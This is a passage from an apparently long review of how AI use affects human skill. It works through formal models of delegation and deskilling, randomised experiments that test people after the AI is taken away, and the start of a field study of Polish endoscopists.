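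If she starts at skill 0.4 and delegation 0.3, learning (0.42) outweighs forgetting (0.24), so her skill rises at a rate of 0.043. The AI's expected error is 0.25 and hers is 0.36, so her delegation also rises, at the faster rate of 0.069. For a while, both her skill and her output improve. But she practises less as she delegates more, and her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she is delegating about 40 percent of her tasks. She never reaches 0.5, the level at which she would start taking tasks back. Her skill then falls while her delegation keeps rising, and she ends in the low-skill state.

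If she had started with the same skill but delegated only 20 percent, she would have passed 0.5 in time and ended up fully skilled. The outcome is path dependent, meaning that a small difference at the start can lead the same person with the same AI to opposite outcomes. Solving the equations numerically puts the dividing line at about 24 percent delegation for someone with a starting skill of 0.4, about 7 percent at 0.2, and about 62 percent at 0.8. Beginners like Paul can therefore delegate very little at the start without losing their skill. Even someone much better than the AI can lose her skill if she starts by delegating most of her work, because she gets out of practice faster than she cuts back.

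A better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill state. She keeps delegating more until her skill matches the AI's, so with a better AI she needs more skill before she stops. The wider gap between them also makes her shift work to it faster. Suppose she starts at skill 0.4 and delegation 0.3 again, but with an AI whose skill is only 0.4. She already matches it, so she doesn't delegate more. Her skill keeps rising, she overtakes the AI, and she takes back all the work. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* proves more generally that a better AI never moves anyone off the low-skill side, and that for any imperfect person who delegates at all, some AI is good enough to put her there.

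The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of friction. Suppose friction put her off delegating each task as much as an extra error of 0.11 would. In deciding whether to delegate, she would then treat the AI's error of 0.25 as 0.36, which is the error of an AI with skill 0.4. She would therefore delegate as if she had the weaker AI and end up fully skilled.

At the start, her average error is 0.327 with the AI and would be 0.36 without it. In the long run, she makes the AI's error of 0.25 on everything, whereas without the AI, practice would have brought her error towards zero. This long-run comparison depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfection, while the AI's skill stays at 0.5.

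### Losing skill knowingly

The person in this model looks only at how well she and the AI are doing now. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask whether foresight would protect her. Their decision-maker knows exactly how AI use will affect skill and chooses the level of use, u, between 0 and 1, that gives the most output over time. Output at any moment is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

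where S is again the worker's skill and, without AI, also her output. The part (1 − u)S is what she produces herself. α (alpha) is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β (beta) is how much its contribution depends on her skill. γ (gamma) makes each further bit of AI use less valuable, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill changes according to

dS/dt = κ[(1 − u)(M − S) − uS]

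where M is the most skill she could attain and κ (kappa) is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If she keeps AI use constant, her skill settles at M(1 − u), so someone who uses the AI half the time ends up with half her potential. The decision-maker also has a discount rate, δ (delta), which says how quickly future output loses importance. At 0.1 a year, output ten years away counts about 37 percent as much as output today.

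When β is 1, the AI helps novices and experts equally. In an example of this case, γ, M and α are 1, κ is 0.3, δ is 0.1, and the worker is fully skilled when adopting the AI. A unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ) = 2.5 in discounted future output. Full AI use would initially remove skill at a rate of 0.3 a year, so each unit of use reduces discounted future output by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The immediate gain per unit of additional use is 1 − 2u. The best level of use is u = 0.125, where this gain equals the future loss.

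Output jumps from 1 to 1.109 when the decision-maker adopts the AI. Her skill then drifts down to 0.875, which lowers output to 0.984. After almost seven years, output falls below what she would have produced without the AI and stays there. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. She accepts it because the gains come before the losses. Discounted over all time, output is worth 10.16 with the AI and 10 without it. Warning her about deskilling would not change her decision, because she has already taken it into account.

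The result depends on how good the AI is. The table keeps the other settings and changes only α.

| What the AI adds by itself (α) | AI use chosen | Skill in the end | Output at adoption | Output in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Skill falls in every row where she uses the AI, but output ends up below 1 only when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. A mediocre AI lowers output because it is good enough to adopt but not good enough to make up for the lost skill. When α is 2.75 or higher, the best policy is to delegate everything.

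### When someone else sets the level of use

A steady-state loss doesn't necessarily harm a worker who chose it, just as spending savings early doesn't necessarily harm the saver. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker would have been better off over her whole career if nobody had adopted the AI. A worker who shares the decision-maker's aims and chooses her own level of use can't fall into this trap, because she could have chosen not to use the AI at all.

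A short-sighted manager can put the worker in this trap. With α at 1, a manager with a discount rate of 0.5, roughly a two-year horizon, sets AI use at 0.31 instead of 0.125. At the worker's own discount rate of 0.1, her career is then worth 9.80, compared with 10 without AI. In this example, she is in the trap whenever the manager's rate is above 0.3. This can happen even if he is careful and well informed, because most of the loss comes after he has moved on.

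She can also fall into the trap under a patient manager if she values her skill in ways the firm doesn't count. Caosun and Aral add a term for this, ω (omega) times S, to the worker's side only. It covers side projects, membership of an intellectual community and being able to understand things for herself. In the same example, the patient manager's choice leaves her worse off than having no AI if ω is above 1/6, meaning that a unit of skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her as it is to output. If ω is 1/3 or more, she would choose not to use the AI at all.

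Caosun and Aral also use ω for the value of being able to change jobs. In their example, a software engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to protect her coding ability than one in a company town. So ω combines non-instrumental value with the bargaining power that Ford's workers had while other shops were still hiring.

Differences between workers matter when β is not 1. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from the AI and use it more. This corrects itself, because heavy use lowers their skill, which lowers their use. If β is below 1, the AI partly replaces skill, a case Crowston and Bolici describe as levelling. The least skilled workers then use it most, lose skill and come to use it even more. Caosun and Aral show that when this effect is strong enough, workers split permanently into two groups. In one of their examples, where the maximum skill is 5, workers who start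 below about 1.67 end with no skill, and those who start above it reach 5.

A more short-sighted manager raises that threshold, so a junior who would have become an expert by making her own choices can end up with no skill when the manager makes them. The AI may narrow the gap between junior and senior staff at first, when a firm is most likely to measure it, but later widen it permanently.

### An AI that can teach

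Both models treat AI use as time away from practice. In Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, using the AI is how the person learns. Their main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection. The AI picks the tests, and the doctor interprets the results herself. If she is right about the average patient, her expected squared error is

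error = sum of a² over tests left out + sum of (a − b)² over tests ordered

where a is the weight a test result really deserves and b is the weight she gives it. A test she badly misreads can do more harm than good.

Suppose three tests deserve weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. She overrates the most informative test so much that the AI gets the best result today by leaving it out, which gives an error of 0.0925 instead of 0.2525 with all three. Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the AI orders all three tests each time, her error is zero after the first patient, but if it always leaves out the most informative one, her error stays at 0.09 because she never learns that test's weight.

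Leaving the test out is still better over two patients (0.1825 in total against 0.2525), but teaching is better over three or more. If the AI's designer gives later patients less weight, teaching is better as long as each patient counts at least 64 percent as much as the one before.

Noti and colleagues call this a trade-off between a fixed and a growth mindset. They prove that the AI can always do as well as possible by ordering the same tests every time, so it never needs to start with easy tests and introduce hard ones later. The choice shifts towards more informative tests when the designer is more patient or the doctor learns faster. An impatient designer can therefore leave the doctor with a mistaken belief permanently, even though the AI can detect the mistake and its goal is for her to be accurate.

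Yet the AI teaches her only because she makes the final decision. In most of the analysis, the AI already has the correct weights, so if it made the prediction itself, it could order all three tests and make no error. Noti and colleagues keep the doctor in charge because regulations and ethical principles require a human to be accountable. The model takes this requirement as given, and her skill matters to output because of it.

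### Paying for a human fallback

Bainbridge's plant operators had to be ready for the day the machine failed. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask how much a firm would pay to keep them ready. The AI performs at level A when it works, and it fails with probability f, in which case the worker does the task alone with skill S. The firm chooses her engagement, h, between 0 and 1, meaning how much of the work goes through her. For a worker less skilled than the AI,

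expected output = (1 − f)[A + e·h(S − A)] + f·S

next period's skill = S + (1 − f)[h(l·f + r) − r](A − S)

Here e is how much her involvement changes the result when the AI is working, l is how fast she learns, and r is how fast her skill erodes. Since S is below A, involving her lowers output today but can raise her skill for tomorrow.

Her skill holds steady when her engagement is r/(l·f + r), where f is the AI's failure rate. With l at 0.5 and r at 0.3, as in one of the paper's illustrations, she needs 57 percent engagement if the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. As with Bainbridge's operators, a more reliable machine gives her less practice, so the firm has to involve her more in the routine work.

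But the firm becomes less willing to do so. If workers can't leave, it values their skill only for the times when the AI fails, so it cuts engagement as failures become rarer. How well the future AI performs when it works doesn't affect the decision. The firm concentrates on its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they learn, and it trains them only up to a target level.

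Singh and colleagues then add a second firm and let workers choose between the two. Pay is the same at both, so workers tend to prefer the job that builds more skill, and firms can use engagement to recruit. A firm can then shift its focus to the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level, because it gives up least by engaging them and extra skill raises their future wages most. Paul, who would have been the first to be trained as a fallback, may now be trained last.

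Mobility doesn't reliably increase investment in skill either. When workers give little weight to what a job teaches them, firms invest no more than they would if nobody could leave, and often less, because a rival can hire the people they train. In one numerical example, two identical firms settle into different roles. One engages its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other doesn't engage them at all and earns 7.732 by drawing on the skill its rival has invested in.

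### How far to trust the equations

None of the four models has been fitted to data on real workers. Several are motivated by experiments in which people did worse after losing access to AI, but their numbers don't come from those experiments. The 24 percent dividing line and the seven good years result from the chosen settings, so they are unsuitable as forecasts.

The equations were also chosen partly for convenience. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* uses the factor S(1 − S) to keep skill within its range, and states that it has no evidence that people learn that way. The two outcomes still occur under many changes to the equations, including several skills instead of one and a person who misjudges the AI, although much of the support for this comes from simulations. The bad outcome is less severe if the person can also learn from the AI's answers. If that learning is as strong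 as forgetting, someone who delegates everything ends up with half the AI's skill instead of none.

Some conclusions depend more on a model's assumptions. Singh and colleagues find that engagement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable, because they assume that people learn both from watching the AI succeed and from coping when it fails. If people learn from only one of these, the pattern weakens or disappears.

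The models also disagree about experts. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps her skill without practice. Under the equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, an expert well above the AI can lose all her skill. We need observations to determine which is closer to the truth.

The models also treat the recovery of lost skill crudely. In Caosun and Aral's model, with κ at 0.3, skill recovers halfway to its maximum about 2.3 years after the worker stops using AI. The model represents the worker by a single skill level, so an expert who has lost her skill recovers no faster than a novice at the same level learns. The same is true of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, so neither model distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling. If people relearn faster than they learn, the models underestimate how quickly Ines would recover her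 skill, but not how quickly Paul would learn.

Most of the results also assume that the AI's quality stays fixed, which is hard to defend over the years these processes take. In the worked example, output takes almost seven years to fall below its level without AI. If α rose from 1 to 1.5 in that time and stayed there, output would approach 1.05 instead of 0.98 and might never fall below that level, but the worker's skill would approach 0.625 instead of 0.875. An improving AI can therefore prevent the loss of output while making the loss of skill worse. Caosun and Aral also mention a change in the opposite direction, in which users who stop questioning the AI bring less of their own judgment to it, which lowers β.

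Researchers could test much of this. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* proposes recording which tasks people delegate and giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The random choice matters because people decide which tasks to keep, so their results on those tasks don't show their general skill. If the model is right, people on opposite sides of the estimated dividing line should diverge. Caosun and Aral suggest that a firm randomly assign workers different levels of AI use and test them without AI every six months.

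### What happens when the AI is good enough

If the models describe learning and forgetting correctly, they are good evidence that lost skill can eventually lower output, and they show that this can happen even when everyone involved is well informed. They don't support the claim that skill matters even if output never suffers, because nearly everything they measure is output or wages.

In these models, a good enough AI removes most of the reasons for keeping the skill. In Caosun and Aral's example, an AI with α at 3 leads to full delegation and no skill, and output ends up at twice its original level. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, more people end up with no skill as the AI's skill approaches 1, but their errors shrink towards zero. In Singh and colleagues' model, if the AI never fails, a single firm stops engaging anyone the AI outperforms. Firms that compete for workers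 might keep engaging them, but only because the model assumes that the market still pays for a skill firms no longer need.

Only the term ω lets skill count for its own sake, so it can give a worker a reason to object to an AI that does everything better. With α at 2.75, where full delegation begins, her career is worth less to her than one without AI only if ω is above 1.33, which means a unit of skill would have to be worth about a third more to her privately than everything it produces at work. Caosun and Aral don't estimate ω, so their model doesn't show whether any worker values her skill that highly.

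## Experiments that take the AI away and test the person

In most of the models, people learn from tasks they do themselves and little or nothing from tasks they delegate. Researchers can check this assumption by letting some people use an AI for a while, then taking it away and giving everyone the same test.

Suppose the fund hires 100 trainees and tosses a coin for each. Those who get heads spend the morning practising credit assessment with an AI, and the others practise without it. In the afternoon, all of them assess a new company unaided. The coin makes the two groups alike on average in talent, schooling and diligence, so if their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the AI. If the trainees had chosen their own groups, the keenest might have avoided the AI and scored well because they were keen.

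Researchers usually give the size of the difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift a typical person past about 8 percent of the group, and a gain of 0.7 SD past about 26 percent. Researchers also report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the AI had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

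Random assignment determines only who has access to the AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the condition that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that each person then does. One trainee may ask the AI for a hint and another for the finished report. Because the trainees chose how to use the AI, comparing them brings back the self-selection problem that random assignment had solved.

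### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment similar to the case of Ines and Paul. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other code ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

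Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the study, reports that the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01) and was largest on the questions about finding faults.

The AI saved about two minutes on average, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. So the AI group's output was slightly better, if anything, but they did clearly worse than the other group when tested without AI. Ines and Paul differed in the same way, and here the difference appeared within an hour.

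Shen and Tamkin think that errors explain much of the gap in quiz scores. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some errors came from Trio. For instance, certain Trio routines run only if the programmer writes "await" in front of them, and anyone who left the word out got a warning and had to work out why. The quiz tested that knowledge. This explanation is plausible and fits the large gap on fault-finding, but the experiment didn't vary errors separately from AI access.

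The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 26 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the true difference between 0.2 and 1.3 SD. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the difference was 1.7 SD, more than twice what the main study found. Small experiments often produce exaggerated results like this.

The earlier pilots also show how hard it is to keep AI out of an online experiment. In the first, 35 percent of the group told to work without AI used it anyway. After an explicit warning, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

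They also used those recordings to sort the AI group by how each person had worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
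| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the upper three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent average of the group without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the AI themselves, so these scores can't show that using it to understand things is harmless. Someone who already half understood the subject would have less need to ask for code and would do better on the quiz anyway. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they were struggling from the start. The stronger half of the group without AI would also have scored above that group's average. The random comparison shows that access to the AI lowered the average score,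 but not which kind of use was responsible. Two of the groups of AI users also had only two or three people.

GPT-4o in a chat window is a much weaker tool than the coding agents of late 2026, which can write, run and correct a program with little involvement from the user. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, which required thinking about the task. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further by leaving users with less to do. That seems likely, though nobody in their experiment used one. The finding about time is probably more outdated than the finding about learning, because a current agent could presumably write both programs in a few minutes. A programmer today would therefore face a much starker choice between finishing quickly and learning the library.

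### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for a small payment.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems unaided. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem by pressing a button. The second experiment repeated this with some corrections. The third used reading questions in the style of an American college entrance exam, five with the AI available and three without.

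| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after AI | Correct, control group | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment has a flaw that Liu and colleagues admit. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so many of the weakest people were removed from the control group but not from the AI group.

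Excluding these people could account for most of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that they would have solved 20 percent of the test problems. Including them would lower the control group's average from 0.74 to 0.60, but the AI group's only from 0.57 to 0.56.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy fractions before the AI appeared and used those to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. The gap shrank to 0.06, or 0.20 SD, but remained significant (p = 0.019). With three test problems per person, the gap amounts to about one more wrong answer for every six people. The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The fairer exclusions are the most likely reason for the smaller effect, but perhaps not the only one. The easy fractions also gave everyone practice, and the control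 group had a panel of worked examples.

The reading experiment also excluded people based on a question they answered before the AI appeared. It found a larger gap of 0.13 (p = 0.007) and significantly more skipping. It is the smallest of the three experiments, so its estimate is the least precise.

These experiments don't clearly show that people became less able to do anything. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, and the control group had just had more practice, including on a problem that reappeared in the three-problem test. The people who had used AI may also have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, and in each experiment the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers. If the people who skipped could have solved those problems, up to about half the gap comes from not trying. The reading result also suggests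 that willingness matters, since an adult can't learn much about reading from five multiple-choice questions.

Liu and colleagues treat this reluctance as a separate finding. They suggest that an AI that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel slow. If that carried over to a job, Paul might give up too early to become an analyst, even if he had the ability. But the participants earned a flat fee of a few dollars and lost nothing by skipping problems, so they may not behave like someone whose career depends on the work. The instructions in the second and third experiments also encouraged only the control group to take their time, which alone could have made that group more persistent.

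At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers got 65 percent of the test problems right. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarifications got 76 percent right, almost the same as the control group.

The remaining 12 percent said they hadn't used the AI at all. They got 89 percent of the problems right, compared with 77 percent for the control group, although neither group had any help. Most likely, people who ignore a button that gives them the answer are better at fractions or more determined than average. People who press it at every opportunity may likewise be worse at fractions or less determined, so we can't treat these differences as effects of the AI. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the three easy fractions at the start, but problems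 that easy would hardly distinguish people who are good at fractions from those who are very good. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

### When asking for help costs something

To learn whether the way people use AI affects what they learn, researchers have to randomly assign something that changes that use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this by charging different prices for AI help. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. One group had no help, a second lost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) per request for help, and a third lost 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents). Each request revealed the correct position of one object.

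People who faced less friction in getting help asked for it twice as often, 6.67 times on average against 3.33. The evidence is weaker than this gap suggests, because a few heavy users can move such averages a lot and the result passes only a looser test than usual (a one-sided p below 0.10). If the result holds up, it supports the idea in the models that even slight friction can change how much people delegate.

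Effects on skill were harder to find. In the final unaided round, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.91). The group that had cheap help was slower, at 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no help and 87 for the group that had expensive help. Since the first round, the number of objects placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.95 in the no-help group, 1.66 in the expensive-help group and 1.32 in the cheap-help group. The difference between the no-help and cheap-help gains again passes only the looser test.

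Wu and colleagues draw their main conclusion from another measure, the share of time each person spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 percent better accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers at the end. Wu and colleagues call the link an association because they randomised the price but let people decide how long to try, so the result doesn't establish that trying longer before asking causes more improvement. Their simulated helper was also more like an answer key than a chatbot, since it was always right and never explained anything.

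### Practice that taught more with AI than without

Other experiments with the same basic design have found the opposite effect. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then tested their writing without it. Those who had practised with the AI improved more, even though they spent less time, typed less and reported less effort. Most members of the public asked beforehand had predicted that the AI would impair learning.

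In a second experiment, Lira and colleagues found a plausible reason for this. People who only looked at a letter written by the AI, and could not edit it, did as well afterwards as people who had practised with the tool. In *Coach not crutch*, a later version of the paper, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report that practice with the AI also beat feedback from human editors and searching the web for examples and tips, and they think the AI taught by example.

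An example can teach a lot about cover letters because most of what makes one good is visible on the page. A learner can see that the letter is short and mentions the employer's needs, and can do the same next time. Less is visible in finished code, which doesn't show the errors the programmer would have made along the way or how to fix them. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group trailed the others most at finding faults and least at reading code. So Paul might learn from the AI's drafts how to lay out a credit report, but not how to notice a ship sale in the wrong column. This is a guess based on two quite different experiments, though someone could test it by giving the same people both kinds of question.

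Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students with access to an ordinary chatbot while learning scored higher on a later test without it. Under supervision, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI they liked, and about 70 percent of those did, nearly always ChatGPT. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without access got 56 percent of the questions right, and students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD).

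Some of that gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to break the rules during the test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted cheating, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. A week later they gave everyone an unannounced test, and nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Their new essays, written without AI, were also better by 0.24 SD. These results make a modest gain fairly likely and a serious loss unlikely, at least for these students.

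The students may have gained where the programmers lost because they mostly used the AI to explain concepts. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching than the students without AI. Only 9 percent of the AI users simply had it do the work, and they handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use the AI.

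However, the researchers decided what participants had to gain. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers. Students who finished early still had to wait. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to expect a quiz, but paid them a flat fee and asked them to work as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether they answered questions correctly or skipped them. People seem to learn from AI when learning is their goal. Most jobs are more like the programmers' situation, with a task to finish and little reward for understanding it. The experiments also differed in subject and participants, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but an experimenter could easily randomise the incentive.

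Fixed study time also removes one way AI could reduce learning, by keeping people from stopping sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of an online mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It covers a much longer period than these trials and took place under ordinary conditions, but it had no random assignment.

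The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average learning gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of these studies used tools that teachers or researchers had adapted for learning, which can make a large difference. In the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, an unrestricted chatbot lowered later exam scores, while one that gave hints did no detectable harm. An average over such different tools is a poor guide to how an office chatbot affects its users. Similarly, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD on mostly supervised exams, but from tools that instructors had built for their own courses.

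Fan describes a trial of an unrestricted chatbot by Barcaui (2025), in which students who had studied with AI scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. That is the longest delay of any trial described here, and the result is the opposite of what Contractor and Reyes found after a week. In another trial, with 117 students, Fan and colleagues (2025; a different Fan) found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the students knew afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar result from Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, because the consultants could do data science with it but not after they lost access to it.

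The consultants lost nothing they had before, so these last two results do not show harm. They missed out only if they would otherwise have learned data science, and many of them would probably have handed the job to someone else instead.

### Whether people can tell

People deciding what to delegate need some idea of what they lose by it. The programmers who used AI partly noticed this loss. They rated their own learning lower than those without AI rated theirs, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment rated their knowledge the same with or without AI, although those with AI scored higher. But when asked directly how AI had affected their scores, the students who had used it were nearly right, while the control group overestimated the gain. The public made the opposite mistake about the cover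 letters, expecting a worse result than there was.

How well someone works with an AI is a misleading guide to how well they would work without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final unaided speed from their speed in the middle round, the prediction was too high for people who had used help and too low for people who hadn't. A manager who judged trainees by their assisted performance would overestimate their unaided skill, and so would a trainee judging herself. Ines and Paul could avoid this by occasionally doing a case without the AI and checking the result.

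### People who already have the skill

Almost all of these trials are about never-skilling. The programmers had years of experience but were beginners at Trio, and the students knew little about gene editing. The trials offer very little evidence about people like Ines, who may lose an ability they already have.

Fan distinguishes the "formation state", in which a person is still acquiring an ability, from the "stock state", in which the ability is largely formed and the person uses AI to apply it. Someone can be in both at once, like an experienced programmer learning a new library. Researchers have two main sources of evidence about AI and skill, which mostly cover different groups of people. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, largely from skilled work, which show what people ask for and get but not what they can do without the AI. Trials do test people without the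 AI, but they involve about a thousand people at most, mainly students and novices. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap".

Fan is mainly worried about learners, because the companies' records don't show whether the next generation is acquiring its skills. The same mismatch also leaves established skills untested, because the records cover experts but include no tests of their skills, and the trials rarely recruit experts. Fan lists eight randomised trials of AI and learning. Five tested students who were still learning. Fan classes two more, including Shen and Tamkin's, as borderline, and Liu and colleagues' as mixed. None of the eight focused on people using a skill they had already mastered.

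One exception is encouraging for Ines. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see what was good in the drafts. The finding is less encouraging for juniors like Paul, although they failed to improve rather than getting worse. It is also in some tension with a trial by Cruces and colleagues (2026), in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later unaided task. Contractor and Reyes also interpret the customer-support study as a sign that the agents learned something from the AI, though Crowston and Bolici interpret it as deskilling.

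The sessions are also far too short to produce the usual kind of deskilling, which takes months or years without practice. Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 15 minutes and ended with an immediate test, and Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour. A small loss after one session might build up over a year of daily use, as the models predict, or it might disappear after a night's sleep or a few problems solved without AI. Liu and colleagues list both questions as open.

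To answer them, researchers would need larger trials as well as longer ones. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect is 16 divided by the square of the effect in SD. An effect of 0.74 SD, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, requires about 29 people per group. An effect of 0.2 SD requires 400, and one of 0.1 SD requires 1,600. Fan recommends planning for effects between 0.1 and 0.2 SD, because real use varies much more than use in a laboratory. Many existing studies are much too small. In a review of 56 of them that Fan cites, only 21 percent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

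Fan proposes recruiting students who already use a general chatbot, recording their use with consent, and testing them without AI immediately, after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. A separate experiment would randomly assign students to an AI that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or evaluates them. For established skills, the equivalent would be something like Caosun and Aral's proposed trial inside a firm. The firm would have to withhold a useful tool from some staff long enough for a skill to fade in the others, and few employers have a reason to do that. The best-known evidence that experts lose skill, the fall in unaided polyp detection among doctors who had used AI, therefore comes from observing a change that hospitals had made for other reasons.

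## Skill loss observed in hospitals, offices and cockpits

When a workplace adopts an automated tool, researchers can follow experienced people through months of real work, which isn't possible in a one-hour trial with students. However, these field studies usually lack random assignment. A hospital decides for its own reasons when to introduce an AI, and if its patients, its workload or the season change at about the same time, researchers may mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the AI.

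### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer if left in place. The AI analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Doctors judge an endoscopist's colonoscopy work by her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients, her rate is 28 percent, no matter how many she finds in each. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. But nobody knows how many of the patients actually had an adenoma, so two rates are comparable only if the patients were similar.

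Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported the fall in unaided detection in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article, reports that the doctors had the AI only on some days, so they kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared three months of these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

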